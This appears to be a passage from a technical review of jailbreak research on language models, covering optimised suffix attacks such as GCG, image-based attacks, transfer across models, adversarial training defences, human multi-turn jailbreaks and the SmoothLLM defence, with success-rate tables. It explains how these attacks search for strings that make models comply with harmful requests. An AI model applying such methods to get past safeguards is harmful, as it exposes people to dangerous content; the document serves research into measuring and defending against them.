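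Carlini and colleagues used two existing search programs, ARCA and GBDA, to attack three models. The first was GPT-2, an early language model with no chat or safety training. The second was a version of LLaMA that could chat but had no safety training. The third was Vicuna, a further fine-tuned version of LLaMA, which they treated as the safety-tuned model.

| Model | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens after | ARCA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens before |
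|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 16% | 67% | 12% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 1% | 6% | 0% |

ARCA, the stronger program, succeeded on 61% of trials with LLaMA but only 8% with Vicuna when its tokens came after the question. Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA, so it looks as if fine-tuning made the model much more robust.

The results for tokens placed before the question don't fit this reading. In that position, ARCA succeeded slightly more often against Vicuna (6% ± 2 points) than against LLaMA (2% ± 1 point). Both rates are low, so the reversal may not mean much, but a general gain in robustness should have appeared in both positions.

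The scoring was also generous to the attacker. In one reply that counted as a success, Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was kidding.

### Testing the attack instead of the model

The 8% has two possible explanations. Write s for the share of conversations in which some string of 30 tokens would work, and d for the chance that the program finds such a string when there is one. Then

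observed success rate = s × d.

An 8% success rate for ARCA could mean that Vicuna is vulnerable in 8% of conversations and ARCA always finds the weakness, or that Vicuna is vulnerable in every conversation and ARCA finds the weakness 8% of the time. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Carlini and colleagues therefore tested the programs on problems with known solutions. They took a fragment of text from Wikipedia, put a very large number of short token sequences in front of it in turn, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for example, whatever comes earlier, but if the earlier text is "The first name [", it closes the bracket instead. The researchers collected rare outputs like this, with a probability of about one in a million, and tested whether each program could find any context that would produce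 them. Brute force had already found one, so a failure meant that the program had missed a solution that existed.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens as the brute-force solution had needed, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Yet the problems had many solutions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which makes 2.5 billion two-token contexts, so if one in a million works, the smallest problems have about 2,500 solutions each and the longer ones have vastly more.

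11.1% is not a valid value of d for Vicuna in the formula, because the test used only GPT-2 and harmless target tokens. The test was also harder than the original task, in which ARCA made GPT-2 produce toxic words 84% of the time. Carlini and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so a program that fails on it is unlikely to do well on a chatbot. That is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that Vicuna had weaknesses for ARCA to miss. The test does show that ARCA often misses answers that exist, so its 8% is only a lower bound on Vicuna's vulnerability.

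### The same language model with a picture attached

A better search was already available for images. Carlini and colleagues attacked several open chatbots that accept a picture along with the text, again trying to obtain a particular toxic reply. They measured the change to the picture by its Euclidean distance,

√((x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)²),

where the x's are the original pixel values and the x′'s the altered ones.

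| Model | Attack success rate | Mean distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 | ±0.36 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 | ±1.45 |
| MiniGPT-4, RLHF | 100% | 2.71 | ±2.12 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 | ±0.17 |

In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 2.5 means that each value typically changes by about 0.6% of the range.

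The attack needed almost the same average change to make MiniGPT-4 abusive with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The difference is tiny compared with the spread, so the results don't show that RLHF made the model harder to attack. LLaVA was the easiest to attack. The paper calls it ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the sizes of the changes in its table differ by a factor of three to five.

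MiniGPT-4 connects an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. ARCA had made Vicuna swear in 8% of conversations, but optimised images had a 100% success rate against the same language model in MiniGPT-4.

This attack started from images of random noise, with no picture to preserve and no limit on how far it could change them, so it was not a strict test of perturbation robustness. Later attacks that alter ordinary pictures do face that limit. *JaiLIP* (2025) reports that their success depends largely on the size of the perturbation, and that larger perturbations are easier to see. *HarmBench* (2024), a standardised comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, also found fairly high success rates for optimised images, while pictures that only contained the harmful request as written text did poorly.

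Pixels are easier to optimise than words because they can change by small amounts. Brightening a pixel slightly shifts the model's output slightly, in a direction that calculus can predict. The attacker calculates this effect for every pixel at once, changes each pixel a little in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. Carlini and colleagues needed at most 500 such steps.

Tokens are discrete, so there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient calculation used to attack images also shows how to change those numbers. But the changed numbers almost never match a real token, and the nearest real token is usually so far away that the calculation's prediction no longer holds. The attacker can also adjust only 30 tokens, compared with roughly 150,000 values in a small colour picture.

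For the same reason, the image results don't establish what text attacks can do. A picture enters the language model as lists of numbers that need not match any word, so it may put the model into a state that no typed message can reach. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that an improved text attack might draw harmful output from an otherwise aligned model, but said they could not prove it.

### The better text attack arrives

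A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, introduced the improved attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). *Safetywashing* later used this suffix attack as one of its benchmarks.

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It doesn't specify the rest of the reply, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The attacks of Carlini and colleagues relied on the same tendency. Because tokens are discrete, GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model to see which of them help. An older program called AutoPrompt works in nearly the same way, with a seemingly minor difference in how it picks replacements.

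Zou and colleagues compared the programs on 100 harmful requests, with a separate suffix for each.

| Program | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 99% | 56% |

Every row uses the same models and requests. A researcher who had only GBDA would have reported that Vicuna resists 96% of attacks, while one who had GCG would have reported 1%. Llama 2 had been through RLHF for safety, so GCG's 56% success rate against it supports the conjecture more directly than the 99% against Vicuna.

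This task differs slightly from the earlier one because these prompts ask for something harmful, whereas the conversations in the 2023 test were innocent. Zou and colleagues also ran a test closer to the earlier one, requiring the attack to make the model print an exact harmful sentence. GBDA never succeeded, while GCG succeeded for 88% of sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2.

They also looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They optimised it on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones, where it succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Oddly, suffixes made for individual requests had worked on Llama 2 only 56% of the time. The shared suffix's success shows that suitable suffixes exist for most requests, so GCG must have missed many of them when it worked on one request at a time. ARCA also misses suffixes that exist, and the problem is worse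 there.

Zou and colleagues then built suffixes on two similar open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them against commercial chatbots. They counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, and succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% to Claude 1, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Requests without a suffix had drawn harmful replies at most 8% of the time. They suggest that the OpenAI models may have been easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. Optimising for longer didn't always help, because after a point the suffixes became too specific to Vicuna and Guanaco.

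### Models that refuse but break easily

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested 13 open models and found that suffixes built on one model often failed on others, although the high transfer rates had led many researchers to expect otherwise. The failures were clearest on the six models trained with preference optimisation, either RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco had almost no effect on any of these six. Even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, suffixes did not transfer reliably in either direction.

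This raised a second question, whether the resistance came from preference optimisation itself. Many developers use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. Meade and colleagues collected several such models and trained some of their own.

- Vicuna and Koala imitate conversations with stronger chatbots.
- DistilLlama2 is the Llama 2 base model trained on answers written by Llama 2 Chat.
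- Saferpaca is the same base model trained on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples.
- SelfAlign is the same base model again, trained on answers that a base model had generated from a short list of human-written guidelines.

They first gave the models plain harmful requests from five collections. The 2024 version of *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* reports these averages, based on which replies Llama Guard, a judge model from Meta, classified as harmful.

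| Model (7B) | Safety training | Harmful replies to plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | preference optimisation | 0.0% |
| DistilLlama2 | supervised | 0.2% |
| Starling β | preference optimisation | 1.0% |
| Saferpaca | supervised | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign | supervised | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | supervised | 12.0% |
| Koala | supervised | 20.4% |

On this test, the best supervised models are about as safe as the preference-optimised ones. Meade and colleagues then ran GCG directly against each model, building three suffixes per model on 25 requests. They measured the increase in the attack success rate,

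success rate with the suffix − success rate without it,

and counted a negative result as zero.

After 100 steps of the search, the success rate had risen by 40 points or more for the supervised models but had not risen for Llama 2 7B or Starling β. Longer searches had some effect on the preference-optimised models, but the results varied widely from run to run. On Llama 2 13B, the three suffixes raised the success rate by an average of 4 points, and two of them never produced a harmful reply.

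DistilLlama2 was trained on Llama 2 Chat's answers and refused plain requests almost as reliably, but the search broke it within the first few steps. It had learned to refuse without gaining Llama 2 Chat's resistance to optimised suffixes. Suffixes that worked on a supervised model generally also worked on requests outside the 25 used in the search, including requests for hate speech, a type the search had never used.

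### What else differed between the models

In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a small model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO. The two copies broke equally fast and about equally often. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. They may be right, but the remaining evidence for the claim about preference optimisation comes from models that differ in many other ways. For instance, several of the preference-optimised models had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them.

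*HarmBench* provides an outside check. These are its results for a set of ordinary harmful requests, with a suffix optimised separately for each request.

| Model | Plain requests | With GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 90.0% |
| Koala 7B | 49.5% | 82.5% |
| Starling 7B | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 90.5% |

Llama 2 stands apart here as well. But Starling and Zephyr, both trained with preference optimisation, are no better than Vicuna under attack and far worse without one. Both learned from answers that GPT-4 had ranked or scored, and their results show that optimising for preferences need not teach refusal. Measuring only the increase under attack can also mislead. Zephyr's rate rises by just 7.5 points, which would make it look the most robust of the five, but its rate was already high without an attack.

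Starling's 65% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect refusals that Meade and colleagues recorded. The two studies used different requests and judges. Meade and colleagues also gave Starling Meta's Llama 2 system prompt, which tells the model not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content, and this probably contributed to the difference. They gave the same prompt to OpenChat, a supervised model. OpenChat complied with half of *HarmBench*'s plain requests but only about 2% of theirs, and it also resisted some of the transferred suffixes. The prompt can't explain everything, because Meade and colleagues also used it to train DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign, and all three were quickly jailbroken.

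The evidence better supports the conclusion that Llama 2's safety training, whichever part of it was responsible, made suffixes much harder to find. *HarmBench* found that attack success rates varied greatly between model families but little within them, and were unrelated to model size within a family. It concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) also supports this conclusion. It compared several training objectives, mainly against an attack that writes the first words of the model's reply. Two new objectives kept success rates consistently low, and they also improved resistance to suffixes and to attacks spread over several turns. The effect of preference optimisation therefore depends on the objective used. Preference optimisation also differs from training directly on optimised suffixes,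 which none of the models that Meade and colleagues compared had received.

### How hard had the search tried?

Meade and colleagues describe preference-optimised models as extremely hard to jailbreak even when the search targets them directly. Their search runs could take up to 24 hours and averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 for Zou and colleagues. They argue that this is more computing power than an ordinary attacker would have.

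Still, many runs against the preference-optimised models ended without a single harmful reply, even to the 25 requests used in the search. Given the experience with ARCA, such a run is weak evidence of robustness. For Llama 2 7B there is also direct evidence that the search missed an effective suffix. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original GCG experiment on it with three suffixes, the best one succeeded on 84.6% of the requests used in the search. The average was 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. On new requests the best suffix reached 59.7%. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, which is a looser standard than Llama Guard. Even so, one suffix stopped Llama 2 from refusing most requests, while other runs with the same program and settings did much worse.

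This amounts to an unplanned known-solution test, and GCG only partly passed it. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found the same unevenness in a larger experiment, reported in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran the search 100 times on each of 100 requests, producing 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others. A failed run therefore doesn't show that the request is safe, or even that the suffix is harmless.

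Meade and colleagues also tried two other attacks, but these results should be read with more caution. Their BEAST suffixes succeeded on 33.3% of requests with Vicuna-7B, whereas BEAST's developers had reported 95.0%. For AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, the figures were 46.7% and 97.7%. Meade and colleagues used these attacks to show that transfer is unreliable in general, but an attack that works poorly on its own target is not a fair test of transfer. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between supervised and preference-optimised models, which used only GCG.

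The 2025 result for the supervised models is therefore more certain than the result for the preference-optimised models. The supervised models did break, and no stronger attack could change that. This proves that a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when a short string of tokens is added. The preference-optimised models' resistance was measured only against GCG with a day of computing, and a better attack program could break them more often.

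The same caveat applies to newer results. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found that optimised suffixes still jailbreak smaller models, while larger ones resist them, but they ran their attacks with limited computing power. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designed and tested new suffix-search algorithms by itself that outperformed existing ones written by human researchers.

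## Adversarial training against suffixes, and the attacks it does not cover

Adversarial training runs an attack while the model is being trained and teaches the model to refuse the prompts the attack finds. It can be used against optimised suffixes, which the models Meade and colleagues compared had not been trained to resist. A model trained this way can resist nearly every suffix and still comply when someone rewords the request.

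### The inner and outer steps

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a training input and y is the answer the model should give. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. T(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may use on x. For a suffix attack, x + δ means the request x followed by the suffix δ.

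The inner step, the maximum, is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches T(x) for the perturbation that increases the loss the most. The outer step, the minimum, keeps that perturbation and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. The perturbation then works less well, so the attack searches again, and the two steps alternate until training ends. Training on a fixed list of attack prompts omits this repeated search. According to *HarmBench*, a 2023 experiment of that kind reported negative results.

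Any wrong label will do for an attack on a classifier, whereas a jailbreak aims at a particular harmful text. In the version that *HarmBench* introduced, the inner step looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin a chosen harmful reply t. The outer step reduces the sum

−log(1 − P(t | x + δ)) − log P(refusal | x + δ) − log P(good answer | harmless request).

The first term shrinks as the harmful reply becomes less likely, and the second shrinks as a stock refusal becomes more likely. The third term comes from ordinary conversations. Without it, training can produce a model that refuses everything, like the toy model Refuser.

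### Training on a moving pool of suffixes

Training against suffixes is difficult because building them takes so much computing time. The GCG search takes about 20 minutes to build one suffix against a model with 7 billion parameters, so building new suffixes for eight requests at each of 500 training steps would take a single graphics processor about 56 days.

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), the method in *HarmBench*, avoids this by reusing suffixes from earlier steps. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each with a prompt and the harmful text that the attack is meant to produce. At every training step it draws eight cases at random, improves their suffixes with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the weights. Every 50 training steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Training the base model Mistral 7B for 500 steps took 16 hours on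 eight processors.

Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it comes from the same base model and was not trained to avoid harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates on all 400 text requests in the benchmark. PAIR, TAP and stochastic few-shot prompting all use a second language model to write fluent prompts. PAIR revises its prompt based on the target's reply, TAP tries several revisions at once, and the few-shot method gives the writing model earlier prompts that nearly worked.

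| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt suffix | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
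| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 had the lowest GCG success rate of any open model in the comparison. (The paper's text gives 5.9%, against 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which differs slightly from the full results above.) But TAP succeeded against R2D2 almost as often as it did against Zephyr. The contrast is sharper on the 200 requests that need no accompanying text, where GCG never succeeded against R2D2 but TAP succeeded on 76.5%, compared with 83.0% against Zephyr.

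Llama 2 is far weaker than R2D2 against suffixes but far stronger against fluent prompts. Meta had trained it over several rounds on attacks that people wrote by hand, so each model does best against the kind of attack used in its training.

R2D2 cut the success rate of the human-written templates from 66.0% to 13.6%. These templates are readable too, so readability alone doesn't explain which attacks succeed against R2D2. The templates contain the harmful request word for word, as a suffix attack does, whereas PAIR and TAP reword it. R2D2 may have learned to recognise the original wording of a request even when the text around it is unfamiliar. *HarmBench* did not test this, and reports only that the gains are smaller for attacks unlike GCG.

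The top two rows show that adding an optimised suffix lowered R2D2's rate of harmful replies from 14.2% to 5.5%. The difference comes mostly from requests that refer to an accompanying passage, such as personal details about a voter. R2D2 complied with 48% of these without a suffix and 21% with one. It seems to have learned, in part, to treat a suffix as a sign of a harmful request, which helps only against attacks that use suffixes.

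### Where the protection stops

R2D2's set T(x) contains the request followed by any string of a given number of tokens. A rewording of the request is not in that set, so the inner step never finds one, the outer step never trains the model on one, and any resistance to rewording is a by-product. The objective doesn't guarantee robustness even to suffixes, because GCG finds a damaging suffix but not necessarily the worst one, and training covers only a sample of requests.

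In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how far protection extends beyond the attack used in training. They turned models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. An attack succeeded if it flipped a model's correct label without changing the true answer, so these experiments measure perturbation robustness and not jailbreak resistance. Even a model with 7.6 million parameters can do classification, so they could compare it with models more than a thousand times larger.

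In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 new examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%. They then changed the attack:

- Against BEAST, a weaker method of building suffixes, the protection carried over at every model size.
- When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones gained it slowly or stopped improving.
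- When the string went at the front, no model reliably resisted it.

The last result comes from a single run, because attacking the start of a text takes a lot of compute. Still, the attack used the same kind of search and produced the same sort of string, differing only in position. Training against strings at the end of the text did not reliably protect the model against strings at the beginning.

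An attack's length seems to matter less than its position in the prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Fu and colleagues, who found in theory and in experiments that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. If that relation held exactly, training on ten-token suffixes would help against suffixes of about a hundred tokens. The training would still give no protection against an attack that doesn't use a suffix.

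Howe and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one about fifty times smaller, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 did refuse harmful requests more reliably under attack, but those models had already received safety training.

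With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. Howe and colleagues also found that when the defender doubles the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker can maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size they studied, though a smaller one against larger models. They suggest that if this advantage keeps shrinking as models grow, defence could eventually require less computing power than attack. Their calculation assumes that the defender knows which kind of attack to train against, and they found that the balance was worse for the defender when the attack was new.

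### Perturbing numbers instead of words

Much of R2D2's cost comes from searching among tokens, which is slower than adjusting numbers as image attacks do. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, therefore perturbs each token's embedding, the list of numbers E(v) that the model uses for token v. The input becomes

E(v₁) + δ₁, E(v₂) + δ₂, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with every δᵢ no longer than ε.

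The search takes ten gradient steps. For most of their models, Xhonneux and colleagues set ε between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. R2D2 takes about 128 times as much computation to produce one adversarial example, and 299 times as much for training overall.

These altered embeddings rarely match real tokens, so it isn't obvious that training on them should help against typed attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation using a simplified model, the linear transformer. It derives a bound on the model's error under attacks on the original input, and the bound shrinks as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. Real language models are much more complicated, and the result does not show which jailbreaks the training will cover.

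Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation further in, to the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the model's layers. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) skip the inner search. Their method, ReFAT, removes a direction associated with refusal from the activations and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. To justify this shortcut, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random perturbations of the same size. They found that the direction was close to the most damaging when it was taken from the last few layers. This is weak evidence that the shortcut approximates the worst possible perturbation, because a real search would probably find something more damaging than the best of 99 random guesses.

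They compared the methods on harmful requests from two collections and averaged the results from three judge models. These are the attack success rates for Mistral 7B.

| Additional training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Refusal examples only | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
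| R2D2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| CAT | 9.7% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |

Training on ordinary refusal examples, without perturbations, hardly helped against suffixes but reduced PAIR's success rate by 26 points. R2D2 and CAT helped a lot against suffixes, but against PAIR they did about as well as refusal examples alone, with CAT slightly worse. For this model, most of their apparent gain against PAIR could have come from training on refusals rather than from the perturbations.

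CAT did better on the other two models in the comparison. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded 29.1% of the time after refusal training and 16.1% after CAT, and on Gemma 7B the figures were 29.5% and 14.8%. Training on numbers that match no text can therefore protect against fluent prompts, but not dependably. Yu and colleagues tested LAT only on Llama 3, using a model that LAT's developers had released. LAT was the best method against GCG, which succeeded 9.1% of the time, but PAIR still succeeded 20.7% of the time. After ReFAT, GCG succeeded more often (13.3%) than PAIR (11.5%).

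ReFAT's results varied least across the attacks, and it required the least extra computation, about half a forward pass per training step. Its large lead in the last column is expected, because it trained on the perturbation that attack uses. Some GCG prompts still broke the Llama 3 version, and it often answered these in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this happened because the instructions they used to calculate the refusal direction were too uniform in language and style.

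### Putting several attacks into training

If protection follows the training set, an obvious remedy is to enlarge the set. *MixAT* (2025) does this by combining persuasive rewrites with embedding perturbations. Let R(x) be the available rewrites of a request x. The inner step then searches

T(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), δ no longer than ε }.

The procedure rewrites the request, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. Half of the training batches start from the plain request instead, because a model trained on too many disguised requests can become worse at refusing plain ones.

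The experiments include models trained on each ingredient alone. The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr 7B and for R2D2, which has the same base model. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, counting some attacks not listed here.

| Perturbations in training | Plain request | GCG | Persuasive rewrites | TAP | PAIR | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
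| None | 85.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 7.5% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 2.5% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Rewrites | 17.5% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| Rewrites and embeddings, in separate batches | 2.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Embeddings of rewrites | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
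| Embeddings of rewrites, plus suffixes | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The model trained on suffixes stopped every GCG attack but let 65% of persuasive rewrites through, while the model trained on rewrites stopped nearly all rewrites but let 55% of GCG attacks through. An attacker who could try every attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests with either model. Testing each model only against the attack used in its training would have made both look nearly unbreakable.

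The combined method reduced the figure in the last column to 15%. PAIR and TAP never succeeded against it, although neither had appeared in training. Both produce fluent rewrites of the request, so they are not very different in kind from the attacks used in training. GCG remained the main weakness until the researchers added some suffixes to the training mixture, which increased training time from about two hours to sixteen. Both combined models also refused more harmless requests than the original Zephyr.

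These percentages come from only 40 requests, so a result of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%. The R2D2 figures also conflict with the earlier ones. *HarmBench* found that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 48% of requests and TAP on 60.8%, compared with 7.5% and 15.0% here, but it found a lower success rate for persuasive rewrites. The small sample can't account for gaps that large, so the attacks or the scoring must have differed as well. In both studies, though, at least one kind of fluent rewriting defeated R2D2 on most requests, while suffixes almost always failed.

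*MixAT* also shows that the repeated inner search is worth the extra computation. When the researchers instead trained Llama 3 8B on attacks prepared in advance against the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. The combined method worked on larger models too. With Qwen2.5 32B, at least one attack succeeded on every request before training and on 7.5% of requests afterwards.

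Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation this kind of training requires. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), for instance, again cites the computation needed to generate attacks from tokens as the reason for working with embeddings.

### People with half an hour and a chat window

All the attacks described so far use a single prompt. But a user can also reply to a refusal, ask something harmless first, or build on an earlier answer. None of the sets T(x) described above includes such conversations.

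For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B in this way. The testers saw only a chat window and had no access to the model's weights. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request, each starting afresh. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the reply harmful.

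Of the four defences, only LAT used adversarial training. Representation rerouting alters the model's activations so that the model cannot complete a harmful answer, and CYGNET, a commercial model, uses a related mechanism. DERTA trains a model to switch to a refusal even after it has begun a harmful answer. The table gives success rates on 240 requests from *HarmBench*.

| Defence | GCG | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
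|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 2.9% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Representation rerouting | 2.9% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The automated-attack figures for CYGNET come from its developers, who tried a somewhat different list of attacks and may have used a different system prompt. Li and colleagues ran the automated attacks on the other three models themselves.

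Six automated attacks together broke the LAT model on one request in ten, while human testers broke it on three in four. A successful jailbreak of this model took 17 minutes on average. Across all the defences, about 92% of successful jailbreaks needed more than one turn. Some testers asked a series of questions that each looked innocent on its own, a tactic Rando and colleagues also describe.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the testers had other advantages. They could think about why an attempt failed, change tactics for each model, and choose among three settings for the randomness of its replies. Li and colleagues did not run a version that limited people to one message. They also report no human success rate for Llama 3 without a defence, so it is unclear how much LAT hindered the testers. In a survey afterwards, one tester called the LAT model stronger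 than most models, while another found it only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3.

They left out R2D2 because they wanted defences that did not target a particular attack. The LAT result is therefore more informative about adversarial training, because LAT perturbs activations to avoid depending on any one form of prompt, and people still found prompts it did not cover.

The defences also ranked differently under automated tests than under human attack. CYGNET had the best automated results of the four, but people broke it considerably more often than representation rerouting. The low success rates in *MixAT* also come from automated attacks, so they don't show how well its models would resist a patient person in a long conversation.

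## Random smoothing, and what its guarantee covers

Adversarial training changes the model's weights. A developer can instead alter each prompt before it reaches the model, even if they can use the model only through a company's interface. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence of this kind and proved a guarantee for it, but the guarantee covers only attacks that fail when the prompt is changed slightly.

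The defence, also called SmoothLLM, exploits the fact that a search such as GCG tunes a suffix to one exact string, so changing a few characters usually makes it fail. In the researchers' tests, GCG suffixes jailbroke Vicuna on 98% of requests and Llama 2 on 51%. When the researchers inserted random characters amounting to 10% of the suffix, or overwrote a continuous patch of that length, the success rate fell below 1%.

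SmoothLLM turns this into a procedure with four steps.

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, alter a share q of the characters at random. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence has no way of knowing where a suffix begins.
3. Run the model on every copy and have a judge mark each reply as jailbroken or not.
4. Take the majority verdict, and return one of the replies that agree with it.

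If the model gives harmful replies to more than half of the copies, the user therefore receives a harmful reply. A developer with a perfect judge could withhold whatever it marked as harmful, without needing the vote. But the judge can be much cruder, as in the suffix experiments, where it was a list of stock refusal phrases that can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

Random smoothing comes from image research. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the 2019 method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which repeatedly adds random noise to an image and combines the classifier's answers into one label. They proved that this label stays the same for every change to the image up to a size that can be calculated. The noise consists of small numerical shifts, which have no direct equivalent in text, so Robey and colleagues used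 random characters instead. Their proof needs an extra assumption about the attack.

### The guarantee, worked through

The guarantee assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. The probability α that a single altered copy defeats the attack is then the probability that the random changes alter at least k of those characters.

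Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the defence replaces M characters in each copy. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that exactly i of the replaced characters lie in the suffix is

C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

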